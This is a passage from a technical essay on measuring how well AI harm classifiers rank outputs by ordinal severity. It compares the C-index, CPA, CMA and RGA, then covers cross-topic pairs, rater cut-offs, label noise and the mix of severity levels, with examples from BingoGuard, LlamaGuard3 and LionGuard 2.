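Waegeman and colleagues also studied a plain average of the AUCs at successive cuts, which would be 0.672 for P, 0.944 for Q and 0.500 for R. Gneiting and Walz reject equal weights because they want the coefficient to stay the same when scores and labels swap roles, provided neither has ties, and the plain average can change. Equal weights are also a practical problem for severity because they give a third of the weight to the cut at level 3, which has only one output above it.

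The C-index counts every pair equally, so it is not a weighted average over cuts. With three levels, such an average counts pairs from levels 0 and 2 at both cuts but pairs from neighbouring levels at only one, so no choice of weights can make all three kinds of pair count equally.

### The universal ROC curve

Each cut has its own ROC curve. Gneiting and Walz call the sequence of curves, as the cut rises, a ROC movie. A four-level scale has three cuts, so its movie has three frames. Gneiting and Walz also average the curves into a universal ROC (UROC) curve. Its height at each false positive rate is the weighted average of the separate curves' true positive rates, using the weights from the table above. The area under the UROC curve is CPA, just as the area under an ordinary ROC curve is AUC.

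With the cut at level 1, R ranks five of the six harmful outputs above all the harmless ones and the sixth below them, so the ROC curve starts at a height of 5/6 and stays there until the right edge of the plot. The height is 2/3 at level 2 and 0 at level 3. The weighted average is (24 × 5/6 + 21 × 2/3 + 9 × 0)/54 = 0.630, so R's UROC curve is a horizontal line at that height.

P's UROC curve rises in steps, starting at 24/54, or 0.444, because only the first cut's curve has reached the top. It rises to 0.833 at a false positive rate of 3/7, where P's ranking moves past the three level-1 outputs to the more severe ones, and reaches 1 at 5/9. The shape shows that P misorders some of the harmful outputs, which can't be seen from the value of 0.741 alone.

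Operators should not use the UROC curve to choose a threshold. A false positive rate of 20% corresponds to a different threshold on each of the separate ROC curves, and what counts as a false positive also differs. With the cut at level 1, a false positive is a harmless output, but with the cut at level 3, it may be a level-2 output that the operator wants to flag. Operators should instead choose a threshold from the ROC curve for the relevant cut.

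### What equal steps assume

Weights of *j* − *i* treat the levels as equally spaced, so moving from harmless to mildly harmful counts as much as moving from serious to catastrophic. An ordinal scale such as Microsoft's doesn't establish that the levels are equally spaced.

CPA uses only the order of the labels, so Microsoft's levels 0, 2, 4 and 6 give the same CPA as 0, 1, 2 and 3. But Gneiting and Walz number only the levels that occur in the data, so a missing level disappears from the scale. If we remove the two level-2 outputs from the example, levels 1 and 3 become neighbours, and P's CPA is 0.870. If the gap still counted as two steps, P's CPA would be 0.800. An evaluator comparing results across topics should check that every level occurs in each topic.

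CPA also depends on how finely a rubric divides the levels. Suppose a rubric splits the four harmless outputs into two levels, such as refusals and safe answers, and P happens to order them correctly. The split adds a step to the distance between half of the harmless outputs and every harmful one. P's CPA rises from 0.741 to 0.800, although neither P's scores nor the harm in the outputs has changed. This is another reason to merge levels that don't differ in harm before computing a coefficient.

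Adding levels throughout the scale can have a much smaller effect. In Gneiting and Walz's normal-distribution example, the C-index falls from about 0.88 with two levels to 0.795 on a continuous scale, while CPA only rises to 0.893 because it gives little weight to pairs with nearly equal outcomes. They also simulated scales in between, and CPA varied much less than the C-index. CPA is therefore probably easier to compare between scales of different lengths. However, the simulation used groups of equal size, and severity levels are rarely equally common.

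The choice between the two coefficients may make little difference in many applications. Gneiting and Walz expect them to give similar results in general. When they compared the two on three-day temperature forecasts from around the world, CPA was higher than the C-index throughout, and the relation between them was close to what a normal distribution predicts. P and R show that exceptions are possible, but they are invented classifiers with extreme errors. No published comparison shows how often switching coefficients changes the ranking of real harm classifiers.

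### Letting the ranking of outputs set the steps

Walz and colleagues replace equal steps with steps taken from the data. Their coefficient of monotone association (CMA) ranks all the outputs by severity and gives those at the same level the average of their ranks. If $\bar r_i$ is the average rank at level *i*, then

$$\text{CMA} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (\bar r_j - \bar r_i)\, n_i n_j A_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} (\bar r_j - \bar r_i)\, n_i n_j}.$$

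In the example, the four harmless outputs have ranks 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5. The three at level 1 have an average rank of 6, the two at level 2 average 8.5, and the one at level 3 has rank 10. The steps between neighbouring levels are therefore 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each cut's weight in CPA by the step at that cut gives weights of 84, 52.5 and 13.5. CMA is then 0.800 for P, 0.907 for Q and 0.700 for R, so P is again ahead of R.

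CMA changes less than CPA when a rubric splits a level arbitrarily. Splitting the harmless outputs as described above raises P's CMA only from 0.800 to 0.810. The new levels share the old level's ranks, so the split doesn't move the harmless outputs as a group further from the harmful ones.

CMA can also be defined for the whole stream of outputs that the test set samples. This population version replaces the rank of a level with the share of all outputs below that level plus half the share at it, and weights each pair by the difference between these values for its two levels. An evaluator can then treat the test-set CMA as an estimate of a fixed quantity. Walz and colleagues use this to develop confidence intervals and significance tests.

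Walz and colleagues doubt that CPA can have a population version, except where it equals CMA. Their doubt matters much less for a severity scale with a fixed set of levels than for outcomes such as rainfall, where a larger sample contains more distinct values and so more steps. If the levels keep the same numbers even when some are missing from a sample, the formula for CPA also works with each level's share of the whole stream in place of $n_i$.

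### How CPA and CMA relate to the AUC and Spearman's rho

With two levels there is only one pairwise AUC, so CPA and CMA both equal the ordinary AUC. At the other extreme, every output has a severity of its own, as when raters rank a whole test set without ties. CPA and CMA are then equal again, and if the scores have no ties either, both are

$$\frac{\rho + 1}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The C-index has the same relation to Kendall's tau. Between the extremes, CPA and CMA usually differ, but they are equal whenever all levels have the same number of outputs, because the average ranks are then evenly spaced.

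With ties, an evaluator can still convert Spearman's rho to CMA. If $s_{\text{score}}$ is the standard deviation of the outputs' ranks by harm score and $s_{\text{level}}$ the standard deviation of their average ranks by severity, then

$$\text{CMA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \rho\,\frac{s_{\text{score}}}{s_{\text{level}}}\right).$$

P has a rho of 0.572 on the ten outputs, and the ratio of standard deviations is 1.049. Their product is 0.6, which gives a CMA of 0.800. The same calculation can convert some published correlations to CMA. For example, the correlation of 0.83 that Ding and colleagues reported for their model judge would correspond to a CMA of 0.92 if the five tiers had been equally common and no scores had tied.

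### Rare levels get small steps

CMA's weakness for severity is that it gives common levels large steps and rare levels small ones. The step between two neighbouring levels is half the combined number of outputs at those levels. The most severe outputs are often the rarest, so the step up to the top level is often the smallest. In the example, it is less than half the step from harmless to mildly harmful, though most people would make the step to a catastrophic level the larger of the two.

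The effect is much stronger in a test set that resembles ordinary traffic. Suppose 900 outputs are at level 0, 60 at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The steps are then 480, 45 and 20. Suppose also that a classifier makes R's mistake, scoring all ten level-3 outputs below everything else, but orders every other pair of levels perfectly.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| AUC, cut at level 1 | 0.900 |
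| C-index | 0.893 |
| CMA | 0.890 |
| CPA | 0.794 |

CMA is nearly the same as the binary AUC because 96% of its weight is on the cut at level 1. CPA puts 65% there, so it penalises the mistake about twice as much. CMA is a poor choice on data like these for an evaluator who wants a coefficient that responds strongly to failures on rare, severe outputs.

CMA still measures how well scores predict an output's position in a ranking of all outputs by severity. In that ranking, a level-3 output is close to a level-2 one when few outputs are at either level. Stevens's objection to rank correlation also applies to CMA, because CMA assumes equal steps between ranks, much as CPA assumes equal steps between levels.

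### CMA on language-model outputs

Walz and colleagues applied CMA to language-model outputs, with correctness in place of severity. They tested five methods for estimating how uncertain a model is about its answer. If a method works, answers with lower uncertainty should be more correct. They ran each method on two Llama 2 models and GPT-3.5, with three sets of questions and four automatic scores for correctness, for a total of 180 combinations. CMA uses the correctness scores directly, while the AUC, which earlier work often used, requires a cutoff between correct and incorrect answers.

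On quiz questions from TriviaQA, the values for GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.62 to 0.79. For the basic Llama 2 model on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, 14 of the 20 values were below 0.5. For that model and dataset, the same uncertainty method had a CMA of 0.626 with one correctness score and 0.452 with another, so it looked useful with the first and worse than random with the second. A harm classifier's score could vary in the same way between severity scales that disagree about what makes an output worse.

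The models are old, but the study shows that the method works on language-model data without a cutoff. It provides less evidence about how CMA behaves on a severity scale, because the correctness scores can take many values and a severity scale has only four or five. With hundreds of levels, there is little need to decide how far apart to place them.

### Assigning a value to each level

An evaluator can also choose the steps directly by giving each level a numeric code. Rank graduation accuracy (RGA) uses these codes as they are. *RGA* (Giudici and Raffinetti, 2024) defines the measure with a curve. The evaluator sorts the outputs by harm score from lowest to highest, adds up their severity codes in that order, and plots the running total as a share of the final total. If the codes represent amounts of harm, the curve shows how much of the total harm is in the outputs that the classifier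 scored lowest. With a good classifier, most of the harm is in the outputs scored highest, so the curve does most of its rising near the end.

RGA compares this curve with the best and worst possible ones. The calculation needs only ranks. Multiply each output's code by its rank in the harm scores and add up the results to get a total *S*. Let $S_{\max}$ be the total for a perfect ranking and $S_{\min}$ the total for a completely reversed one. Then

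$$\text{RGA} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}.$$

With codes 0, 1, 2 and 3, P has a total of 68, the maximum is 82 and the minimum is 28, so RGA is 40/54, or 0.741. This is P's CPA, and the match is no accident. RGA always equals

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} (v_j - v_i)\, n_i n_j A_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} (v_j - v_i)\, n_i n_j},$$

where $v_i$ is the code for level *i*. Codes that rise by one give CPA, and average ranks give CMA. With two levels, the difference between the codes cancels and RGA is the AUC, as Giudici and Raffinetti prove.

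Other codes can change the result completely. Suppose an evaluator thinks each harmful level is ten times as bad as the one below and codes the four levels as 0, 1, 10 and 100.

| Codes | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.741 | 0.926 | 0.630 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.481 | 0.996 | 0.143 |

P is now below chance, although it separates harmful from harmless outputs perfectly. Q's one mistake involves a mildly harmful output and barely lowers its score. R's score drops sharply because the output it ranks lowest has 100 of the 123 units of harm in the test set. About 86% of the weight is on pairs that include this output, so the coefficient mostly measures where each classifier happened to place it. Steep codes may reflect a sensible view of harm, but they need a test set with many outputs at the top level.

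### The case for RGA and the criticism of it

Giudici and Raffinetti present RGA as a single measure for yes-or-no, ordinal and continuous outcomes. They also stress its robustness. The calculation uses only the ranks of the predictions, so a few extreme predictions can't dominate the result as they can with squared errors. This applies to the harm scores but not to the severity codes, as the second row of the table shows.

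The paper also uses RGA, less convincingly, to choose which version of an outcome to predict. With data on 473 bank employees, it predicts salary growth in dollars and, separately, whether a salary had at least doubled. The best models had an RGA of 0.910 for growth and 0.785 for doubling, and the paper concludes that the data predict the continuous outcome more accurately. But these are different prediction tasks, and one may be easier than the other. P, for example, has a coefficient of 1.000 with two-valued labels and 0.741 with four equally spaced levels. The higher coefficient is no reason to prefer two-valued labels, because they leave out exactly the pairs that P gets wrong.

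Walz and colleagues criticise RGA because its value can change when someone recodes the labels without changing their order, even though this leaves the information in an ordinal scale unchanged. Giudici and Raffinetti themselves show that RGA stays the same only if the new codes are the old ones multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so in Stevens's terms it needs an interval scale.

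For ordinal data, however, Giudici and Raffinetti say that ranks can replace the labels. Recoding the levels in the same order doesn't change the ranks, so the criticism no longer applies. If outputs at the same level share their average rank, the result is exactly CMA. If they all take the lowest rank at their level, the steps in the example are 4, 3 and 2, and P has an RGA of 0.791. Anyone who reports RGA for severity should therefore state which numbers they used. Like the critics, Giudici and Toscani (2025) say in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* that ordinal data have no natural measure of distance, so most conventional distance measures don't apply to them directly.

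RGA's dependence on the numbers is an advantage if they measure harm. *Adapting Performance Metrics for Ordinal Classification to Interval Scale* makes this point about other measures, arguing that on an interval scale the length of each step matters as well as the order. Severity levels based on the number of people an attack could injure might justify numerical values, but a level that means "gives detailed instructions" has no obvious value.

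### When the choice of steps matters

Often an evaluator can compare two classifiers without settling the steps. For any increasing codes, RGA is an average of the AUCs at the cuts, in which the weight of each cut is

$$(v_c - v_{c-1})\, L_c U_c.$$

If one classifier's AUC is at least as high as another's at every cut, and higher at one or more cuts, its RGA is higher under every increasing set of codes. The same result applies to CPA and CMA. Q and R have equal AUCs at the level 1 cut, and Q has a higher AUC at the other two, so R cannot rank ahead of Q, however much worse each level is judged to be than the one below it.

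If the AUCs favour different classifiers at different cuts, which classifier scores higher overall depends on the codes. P is better than R at the cuts at levels 1 and 3 but worse at level 2, so R is ahead only if the step from level 1 to level 2 is more than twice the other two steps combined. With codes of 0, 1, 6 and 7, for example, R scores 0.652 and P scores 0.638. An evaluator who finds such a large middle step implausible can report that P is better without choosing exact codes.

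By the same calculation, if the two upper steps are equal, P is ahead of Q only when the step from harmless to mildly harmful is more than 3.5 times as large as each of them. Some operators might accept this spacing, for example if their main concern is that nothing harmful gets through. Binary AUC is the extreme case, because it equals RGA with codes 0, 1, 1 and 1, which set the two upper steps to zero. Using binary labels therefore also implies a choice of spacing.

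The C-index needs a separate check because it is not an average over cuts. R can do better than P on the C-index, as it does here, even though P does better with both equal steps and the steps in CMA.

### Choosing between the coefficients

| Measure | Weight of a pair | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 1 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 0.743 |
| CPA | Difference in level | 0.741 | 0.926 | 0.630 |
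| CMA | Difference in average rank | 0.800 | 0.907 | 0.700 |
| RGA, codes 0, 1, 10, 100 | Difference in code | 0.481 | 0.996 | 0.143 |

The C-index is the easiest to explain, and it doesn't require the evaluator to assume how far apart the severity levels are. It is a good main measure when most mistakes confuse neighbouring levels, or when the evaluator also reports the table of pairwise AUCs.

CPA is the better choice when ranking two outputs in the wrong order should count more the further apart their severity levels are, and the rubric's designers tried to make the steps between levels roughly equal. It is also the easiest of the weighted coefficients to check, since anyone with the AUCs and the number of outputs at each level can recompute it. Gneiting and Walz provide software for CPA and the UROC curve in R and Python.

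CMA suits long scales and severity scores derived from comparisons, such as best-worst scaling, where there may be almost as many severity values as outputs and no natural levels to count. On a short scale, the evaluator should first calculate the distances between levels from the share of outputs at each level, then decide whether those distances make sense. If most outputs are harmless, CMA adds little to a binary AUC.

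Explicit values are the most demanding option because the evaluator has to defend each one, explaining, for example, why a level-3 output should count 100 times as much as a level-1 output and not 20 times. The evaluator should fix the values before seeing any results, since anyone who sets them afterwards can often choose which classifier scores higher. On the ten outputs, P's coefficient can fall anywhere between 0.444 and 1, and R's anywhere between 0 and 0.833, depending on which increasing set of codes the evaluator uses.

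## Where severity labels break the assumptions

All of these coefficients assume that a higher severity label means a worse output, whatever the topic and whoever assigned the label. If that assumption is false, the formulas still return a plausible number between 0 and 1, so the evaluator has to check the labels separately. The coefficients' values also depend on how many outputs the test set has at each severity level.

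### Different kinds of harm

In the rubrics from Yin and colleagues, the same level can mean different severity in different topics, even though nearly all the rubrics describe the four levels in the same words, from "low risk" to "extreme risk". For example, general instructions for invading someone's privacy are at level 2, while curse words that insult an individual are at level 3.

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) describes a moderation classifier that the Singapore government uses. Its taxonomy has six categories, and a text can belong to more than one. Four of the categories have two severity levels. For self-harm, level 1 is ideation and level 2 is action. For misconduct, level 1 is socially unacceptable and level 2 is illegal. Insults and violence have no levels. If an evaluator codes all violence as level 1, a death threat ranks below advice on a petty crime, but if all violence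 is level 2, a vague threat ranks above a discriminatory remark. Both choices add pairs of texts to the test set whose order nobody has judged.

Such pairs can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a test set has 50 profanity outputs (40 at level 1 and 10 at level 2) and 50 weapons outputs (10 at level 1 and 40 at level 2). A classifier gives every weapons output the same high score and every profanity output the same low score.

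| Pairs | Number | Correct, with ties as half | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 800 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Different topics | 1,700 | 1,600 | 0.94 |
| All | 2,500 | 2,000 | 0.80 |

The classifier's scores carry no information about severity within either topic, but its C-index is 0.80 because it distinguishes the topics. The overall C-index can also understate how well a classifier ranks severity within topics. Suppose privacy and profanity each have one output at levels 1, 2 and 3, and a classifier ranks the outputs within each topic perfectly but scores every privacy output above every profanity output. Its C-index is 1 within each topic and 0.75 overall.

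A large gap between the same-topic and cross-topic values is therefore a warning sign, and computing the two separately is the simplest check. The remedy is to count only comparable pairs. If $n_{ti}$ is the number of outputs at level *i* in topic *t*, and $A_{tij}$ is the pairwise AUC within that topic, the C-index for same-topic pairs is

$$C_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{i<j} n_{ti}\, n_{tj}\, A_{tij}}{\sum_t \sum_{i<j} n_{ti}\, n_{tj}}.$$

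Two harmful outputs must share a BingoGuard topic for their severity levels to be comparable, but a harmless output can be compared with a harmful output from any topic because level 0 means safe in all of them.

Comparing only responses on the same topic removes most of the pairs. BingoGuard's test set has 988 harmful responses, which form 356,037 pairs with different severity levels. Only 11% of all possible pairs come from the same topic, so about 38,000 usable pairs would remain if every topic had a similar mix of levels. Large topics contribute far more of these pairs than small ones. Violent crime has 143 responses, which can form up to 7,668 usable pairs, while profanity has eight, which can form at most 24. An evaluator should therefore report each topic's C-index as well as the combined one, and state that the test set has too few profanity responses to support a value for that topic.

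Texts with several categories need a stricter rule. One text is clearly worse than another if its level is at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. A text that is both hate speech and an insult is worse than one that is only discriminatory. A text with level 2 hate and one with level 1 self-harm are not comparable, so that pair doesn't count.

LionGuard 2 also returns scores suited to tests within a category. For each category with levels, it estimates the probability $p_1$ that the text is at level 1 or above and the probability $p_2$ that it is at level 2. Their sum, $p_1 + p_2$, is the expected level, which an evaluator can use as the harm score. The main comparison by Tan and colleagues uses yes-or-no F1, so it doesn't test whether the model separates level 1 from level 2.

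Some operators need one review queue for all topics, so they have to rank outputs across topics. Rubrics that weren't written to compare topics can't supply that ranking. Operators can instead ask raters to compare outputs from different topics directly, or have the people responsible for the policy decide which severity levels are equivalent. The evaluator should still report cross-topic pairs separately, because they test agreement with those judgments as well as sensitivity to severity.

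### Raters with different cut-offs

Two people can agree completely about which outputs are worse and still give them different labels. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model this in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. Item *i* has a true severity $V_i$, which nobody can observe, and rater *j* perceives it as $f_j(V_i)$. The probability that the rater gives a score of at least *k* rises with the perceived severity. Both the perception and the probabilities can differ between raters.

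Suppose two raters each label their own set of four outputs, with one output at each of four true severities. A strict rater labels them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient rater labels them 0, 1, 2 and 3. A perfect classifier gives equally severe outputs equal scores and more severe outputs higher ones. It ranks all 12 pairs within the two sets correctly. Of the 16 pairs with one output from each set, it ranks nine correctly, three have equal labels and don't count, and four have different labels but equal severity, so their scores tie. With half credit for those ties, the pooled C-index is 23/25, or 0.92.

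That is a small loss, but pooling can also favour the wrong classifier. If the strict rater labelled all the outputs in one language, pooling would raise the AUC of a classifier that scored that language higher.

Mishra and colleagues studied how demographic groups use such scales in two public datasets. In the first, crowd raters grouped by ethnicity, age and gender scored AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five trained experts also marked each item safe or unsafe. In the second, people of different ages, sexualities and religious leanings rated 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4.

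They compared each group's scores with a yes-or-no reference, taken either from the experts or from the crowd raters outside the group. For a group that uses the scale consistently, the share of items that the reference calls unsafe should rise with each step in the group's score. If $q(s)$ is that share among items with score *s*, their monotonic precision area (MPA) adds up

$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(q(s) - \max_{0 \le j \le i} q(j)\right)$$

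over all the scores and divides the total by its maximum, setting negative results to 0. Their other measure, weighted recall area (WRA), is

$$\text{WRA} = \sum_{s=0}^{K} P(S < s \mid \text{safe})\, P(S = s \mid \text{unsafe}),$$

where *S* is the group's score. This is the probability that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one. It is the ordinary AUC without the half credit for ties.

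With the experts as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA on the images, though their WRA was similar to that of other groups. They separated safe from unsafe items about as well as the other groups did, but their higher scores were a less reliable sign that the experts would call an item unsafe. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe items did not rise consistently between scores 1 and 3. With the other crowd raters as the reference, the Black groups had the lowest values on both measures.

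A low value in these results means that a group's scores disagree with whichever reference was used. It doesn't show whether the group or the reference is right. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, and warn against using the measures to exclude anyone.

The differences also varied with the kind of harm. Measured against the experts, Latinx raters had the lowest MPA of the five ethnic groups on sexual content (0.34, compared with 0.45 for White raters) but the second highest on violence (0.29, compared with 0.31). A single correction for each group would therefore not fit both kinds of harm. In the comment data, groups for whom religion was important had lower MPA, and raters aged 18 to 24 had the best combined results.

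Differences between individuals may matter more than differences between demographic groups. In the image data, chance-corrected agreement was 0.23 to 0.27 within the broad demographic groups and 0.23 to 0.25 between a group and everyone else. People disagreed with members of their own group almost as much as with outsiders, so adjusting only for demographics will leave most of the disagreement.

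Mishra and colleagues argue that the AUC and Kendall's tau miss part of this. In both datasets these measures followed WRA closely, and in the comment data they were almost unrelated to MPA. In a simulation where raters gave every mild item a 0 and every severe item a random score above 0, MPA fell sharply but the AUC and tau barely changed. This is a good objection to checking graded scores against yes-or-no labels. It applies less to the coefficients for several levels, because comparing the scores with a graded reference would have revealed the random order among the severe items.

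A high MPA doesn't prove that a rater distinguishes all five levels of a 0-to-4 scale. A rater whose unsafe share rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the scale gets 0.83, while one whose share is 0 for the two lowest scores and 1 for the other three gets the maximum of 1, despite using the scale much like a yes-or-no label. A low MPA is still a reason to look at a rater's scores.

An evaluator can check whether raters' cut-offs differ in a new test set by having all the raters label some of the same outputs and comparing how often each rater uses each level. Another sign of different cut-offs is a C-index that is clearly higher for pairs in which one rater labelled both outputs than for pairs in which a different rater labelled each.

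The simplest fix is to count only pairs in which the same person labelled both outputs. A shift in that person's cut-offs can't reverse the order of a pair, though it can turn the pair into a tie, which is not counted. If five raters each label a fifth of the outputs, about a fifth of the pairs remain. Each rater should get a random selection, because a rater who sees only mild outputs tells us little about severe ones.

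A model of the raters' thresholds keeps more of the data. The graded response model, from educational testing, can take the form

$$P(S_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - \tau_{jk})}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the severity of output *i*, $\tau_{jk}$ is the severity at which rater *j* gives a label of *k* or higher half the time, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the rater's labels respond to severity. Fitting the model gives each output an estimated severity that allows for who rated it. The raters need some outputs in common, or the model can't tell a strict rater from one who received worse outputs.

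Mishra and colleagues object that such a model puts everyone's perceptions on one scale and treats real differences of view as error. The objection is strong when groups rank the outputs differently, rather than just using different cut-offs. Counting pairs within each rater's labels doesn't resolve this disagreement either, because it averages over conflicting rankings. When groups disagree this way, evaluators should report a C-index for each group's labels and say which group's judgement the operator intends to follow.

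### Wrong labels

Even with one topic and one rater, some labels will be wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the harm scores, their effect on a pairwise AUC has an exact formula.

Suppose level *j* is more severe than level *i*, a share *a* of the outputs labelled *i* truly belong to *j*, and a share *b* of those labelled *j* truly belong to *i*. Let *A* be the true pairwise AUC. We draw one output from each labelled group.

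| Labelled *i* is truly | Labelled *j* is truly | Probability | Chance that the output labelled *j* scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | *j* | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| *j* | *j* | *a*(1 − *b*) | 1/2 |
| *i* | *i* | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1/2 |
| *j* | *i* | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

The last column counts ties as half. Multiplying each chance by its probability and adding up the results gives (1 − *a* − *b*)*A* + (*a* + *b*)/2, so

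$$A_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - a - b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.74. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove the same formula for two-valued labels. They were interested in training, where the formula means that a model with the highest AUC on the noisy labels also has the highest AUC on the true ones. They also give evidence that few other measures have this property.

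Under this formula, two classifiers tested on the same labels keep their order as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, although the gap between them shrinks. An evaluator who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true AUC by dividing the observed excess over 1/2 by 1 − *a* − *b*, then adding 1/2.

However, *a* and *b* are shares of the labelled groups, and for a rare level they can be much larger than the raters' error rate. Suppose 1,000 outputs are truly at level 1 and 40 are at level 3, and raters give 5% of each group the other label. The outputs labelled level 3 then include 38 that belong there and 50 that belong at level 1, so *b* is 50/88, or 0.57, and a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.67. A poor result for the most severe level may come from a small error rate among a much larger number of mild outputs. Experts should recheck every output with the top label before anyone concludes that the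 classifier performs poorly.

The condition that label errors are unrelated to scores often fails. Raters mostly confuse neighbouring levels, especially for outputs near the boundary. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider it reasonable to expect human annotators to make more errors on harder items. A good classifier also gives outputs near the boundary middling scores, so the mislabelled outputs are not a random sample of the outputs at their true level.

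Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives ten outputs the scores 1 to 10. The level 1 outputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the level 2 outputs score 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Only one of the 25 pairs is in the wrong order, so the true AUC is 0.96. A labeller then swaps the labels of one output from each level, which makes *a* and *b* both 0.2.

| Outputs with swapped labels | Observed AUC |
|---|---|
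| The ones with scores 1 and 10 | 0.60 |
| Average over all 25 possible swaps | 0.776 |
| The ones with scores 6 and 5 | 1.000 |

The average matches the formula's prediction exactly, but a single swap can give anything from 0.60 to 1. Errors at the boundary lower the AUC much less than random ones, and here they even hide the classifier's mistake. Applying the correction to the observed 1.000 would give 1.33, which is impossible for an AUC. A corrected value above 1 is a clear sign that the condition has failed, but a value below 1 doesn't show that it holds.

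With more than two levels, mislabelled outputs may also come from a third level. Suppose a fifth of the outputs labelled 1 and a fifth of those labelled 3 truly belong at level 2, and that these errors are unrelated to the scores. If the true values are 0.95 for $A_{13}$ and 0.80 for both $A_{12}$ and $A_{23}$, the observed $A_{13}$ is 0.88, whereas the two-level formula would predict 0.77. Confusion between neighbouring levels therefore lowers the AUC for distant levels less than the two-level formula suggests.

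The last row of the table also shows what happens when a model judge assigns the labels and makes the same errors as the classifier. Suppose the output with score 6 is a mild text in alarming language, and the one with score 5 is a dangerous text in dry technical language. The classifier and the judge both treat the mild text as more harmful. If a second classifier orders all ten outputs correctly, with these two next to each other in the middle, it gets 0.96 on the judge's labels, while the flawed classifier gets 1.000.

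Menon and colleagues (2016) prove a result that covers some errors of this kind. For a broad class of errors that are most common near the boundary, a learner that approaches the best possible AUC on the noisy labels also approaches it on the true ones. The result doesn't guarantee that two imperfect classifiers keep the same order by AUC on both sets of labels. It also requires every output's label to carry some information about the truth. For each output, the chance of error if it belongs to the higher level and the chance of error if it belongs to the lower one must add up to less than 1. A judge that almost always mislabels dry technical recipes can break that requirement.

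Filtering training data with several classifiers can hide the errors they share. For BingoGuard, Yin and colleagues selected hard training responses that an early version of their classifier had judged safe. To avoid including harmless ones, they discarded any that WildGuard and LlamaGuard3 also judged safe. This probably removed many harmless responses, but it also removed any harmful response that all three models missed. The test set avoids this problem because humans inspected its labels. An evaluator who built a test set with the same filter would leave out the failures that matter most for judging those three models.

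Agreement between several judges doesn't remove the errors they share, and keeping only the outputs they agree on can make a test set too easy. For LionGuard 2, Tan and colleagues chose the three language models whose labels best matched those of six human annotators. They discarded training texts on which the models disagreed, which worked better than taking a majority vote. In a test set, the same filter would tend to remove outputs near the boundaries between levels, where disagreement is most likely.

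The best check is to have experts relabel a random sample from each labelled level without seeing the existing labels or the harm scores. The new labels provide estimates of *a* and *b* and a way to test the condition. Among outputs that the experts place at one level, the evaluator compares the harm scores of those originally labelled correctly with the scores of those labelled incorrectly. If the scores differ clearly, the formula doesn't apply, and the evaluator should compute the pairwise AUCs from the experts' labels alone, relabelling more outputs if the sample is too small.

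### The mix of levels

Even with correct labels, the C-index can differ between test sets because it weights each pairwise AUC by its number of pairs. LlamaGuard3's verdicts on BingoGuard's test set show the size of this effect. The earlier table of pairwise AUCs from published verdicts is enough to calculate the C-index for any mix of the four harmful levels.

| Shares of levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | LlamaGuard3 | WildGuard | BingoGuard |
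|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 31, 30 and 26% (the actual test set) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 25% each | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 10, 10, 40 and 40% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 40, 40, 10 and 10% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

LlamaGuard3's C-index is 0.69 with equal shares and 0.62 when most responses are at levels 3 and 4, even though the model is the same. It flags about three quarters of the responses at each of these two levels, so it can't separate them, and nearly half of all pairs in the third row compare a level 3 response with a level 4 response. The change in mix lowers its C-index by more than the gap between any two models in the same row.

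The order of the classifiers can change too. WildGuard is slightly ahead of BingoGuard in the first three rows and slightly behind in the last, where mild responses are common. BingoGuard is better at separating level 1 from level 2, and nearly half the pairs in the last row compare those two levels. Sampling error could explain differences this small, but larger ones could arise in the same way.

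The C-index can differ between two test sets even when a guard model is just as good at telling any two severity levels apart. For example, a developer may run the same guard model on the outputs of an old assistant and a new, safer one. The C-index can rise or fall simply because the new assistant produces fewer severe responses. The developer can check for this by comparing the pairwise AUCs from the two test sets, which should stay about the same if only the mix of severity levels has changed.

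The repair is to choose a mix and state it. If $w_i$ is the share of level *i* in the chosen mix, the reweighted C-index is

$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j A_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j}.$$

For CPA, each weight also includes the difference in level, *j* − *i*. For CMA, the evaluator must first recalculate the average ranks from the chosen mix. Equal shares turn the C-index into the ordinal c-index and are a sensible choice when the mix in use is unknown. An operator with a random, labelled sample of real outputs can use that sample's shares instead.

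Reweighting changes only how many outputs each level contributes. It assumes that the test outputs at each level resemble those seen at that level in real use. This is doubtful for BingoGuard's model-written test responses, because a level 4 response from real traffic might be much less obvious than a model-written one. Reweighting also can't make up for a level with too few test outputs.

### The case for ordinal labels

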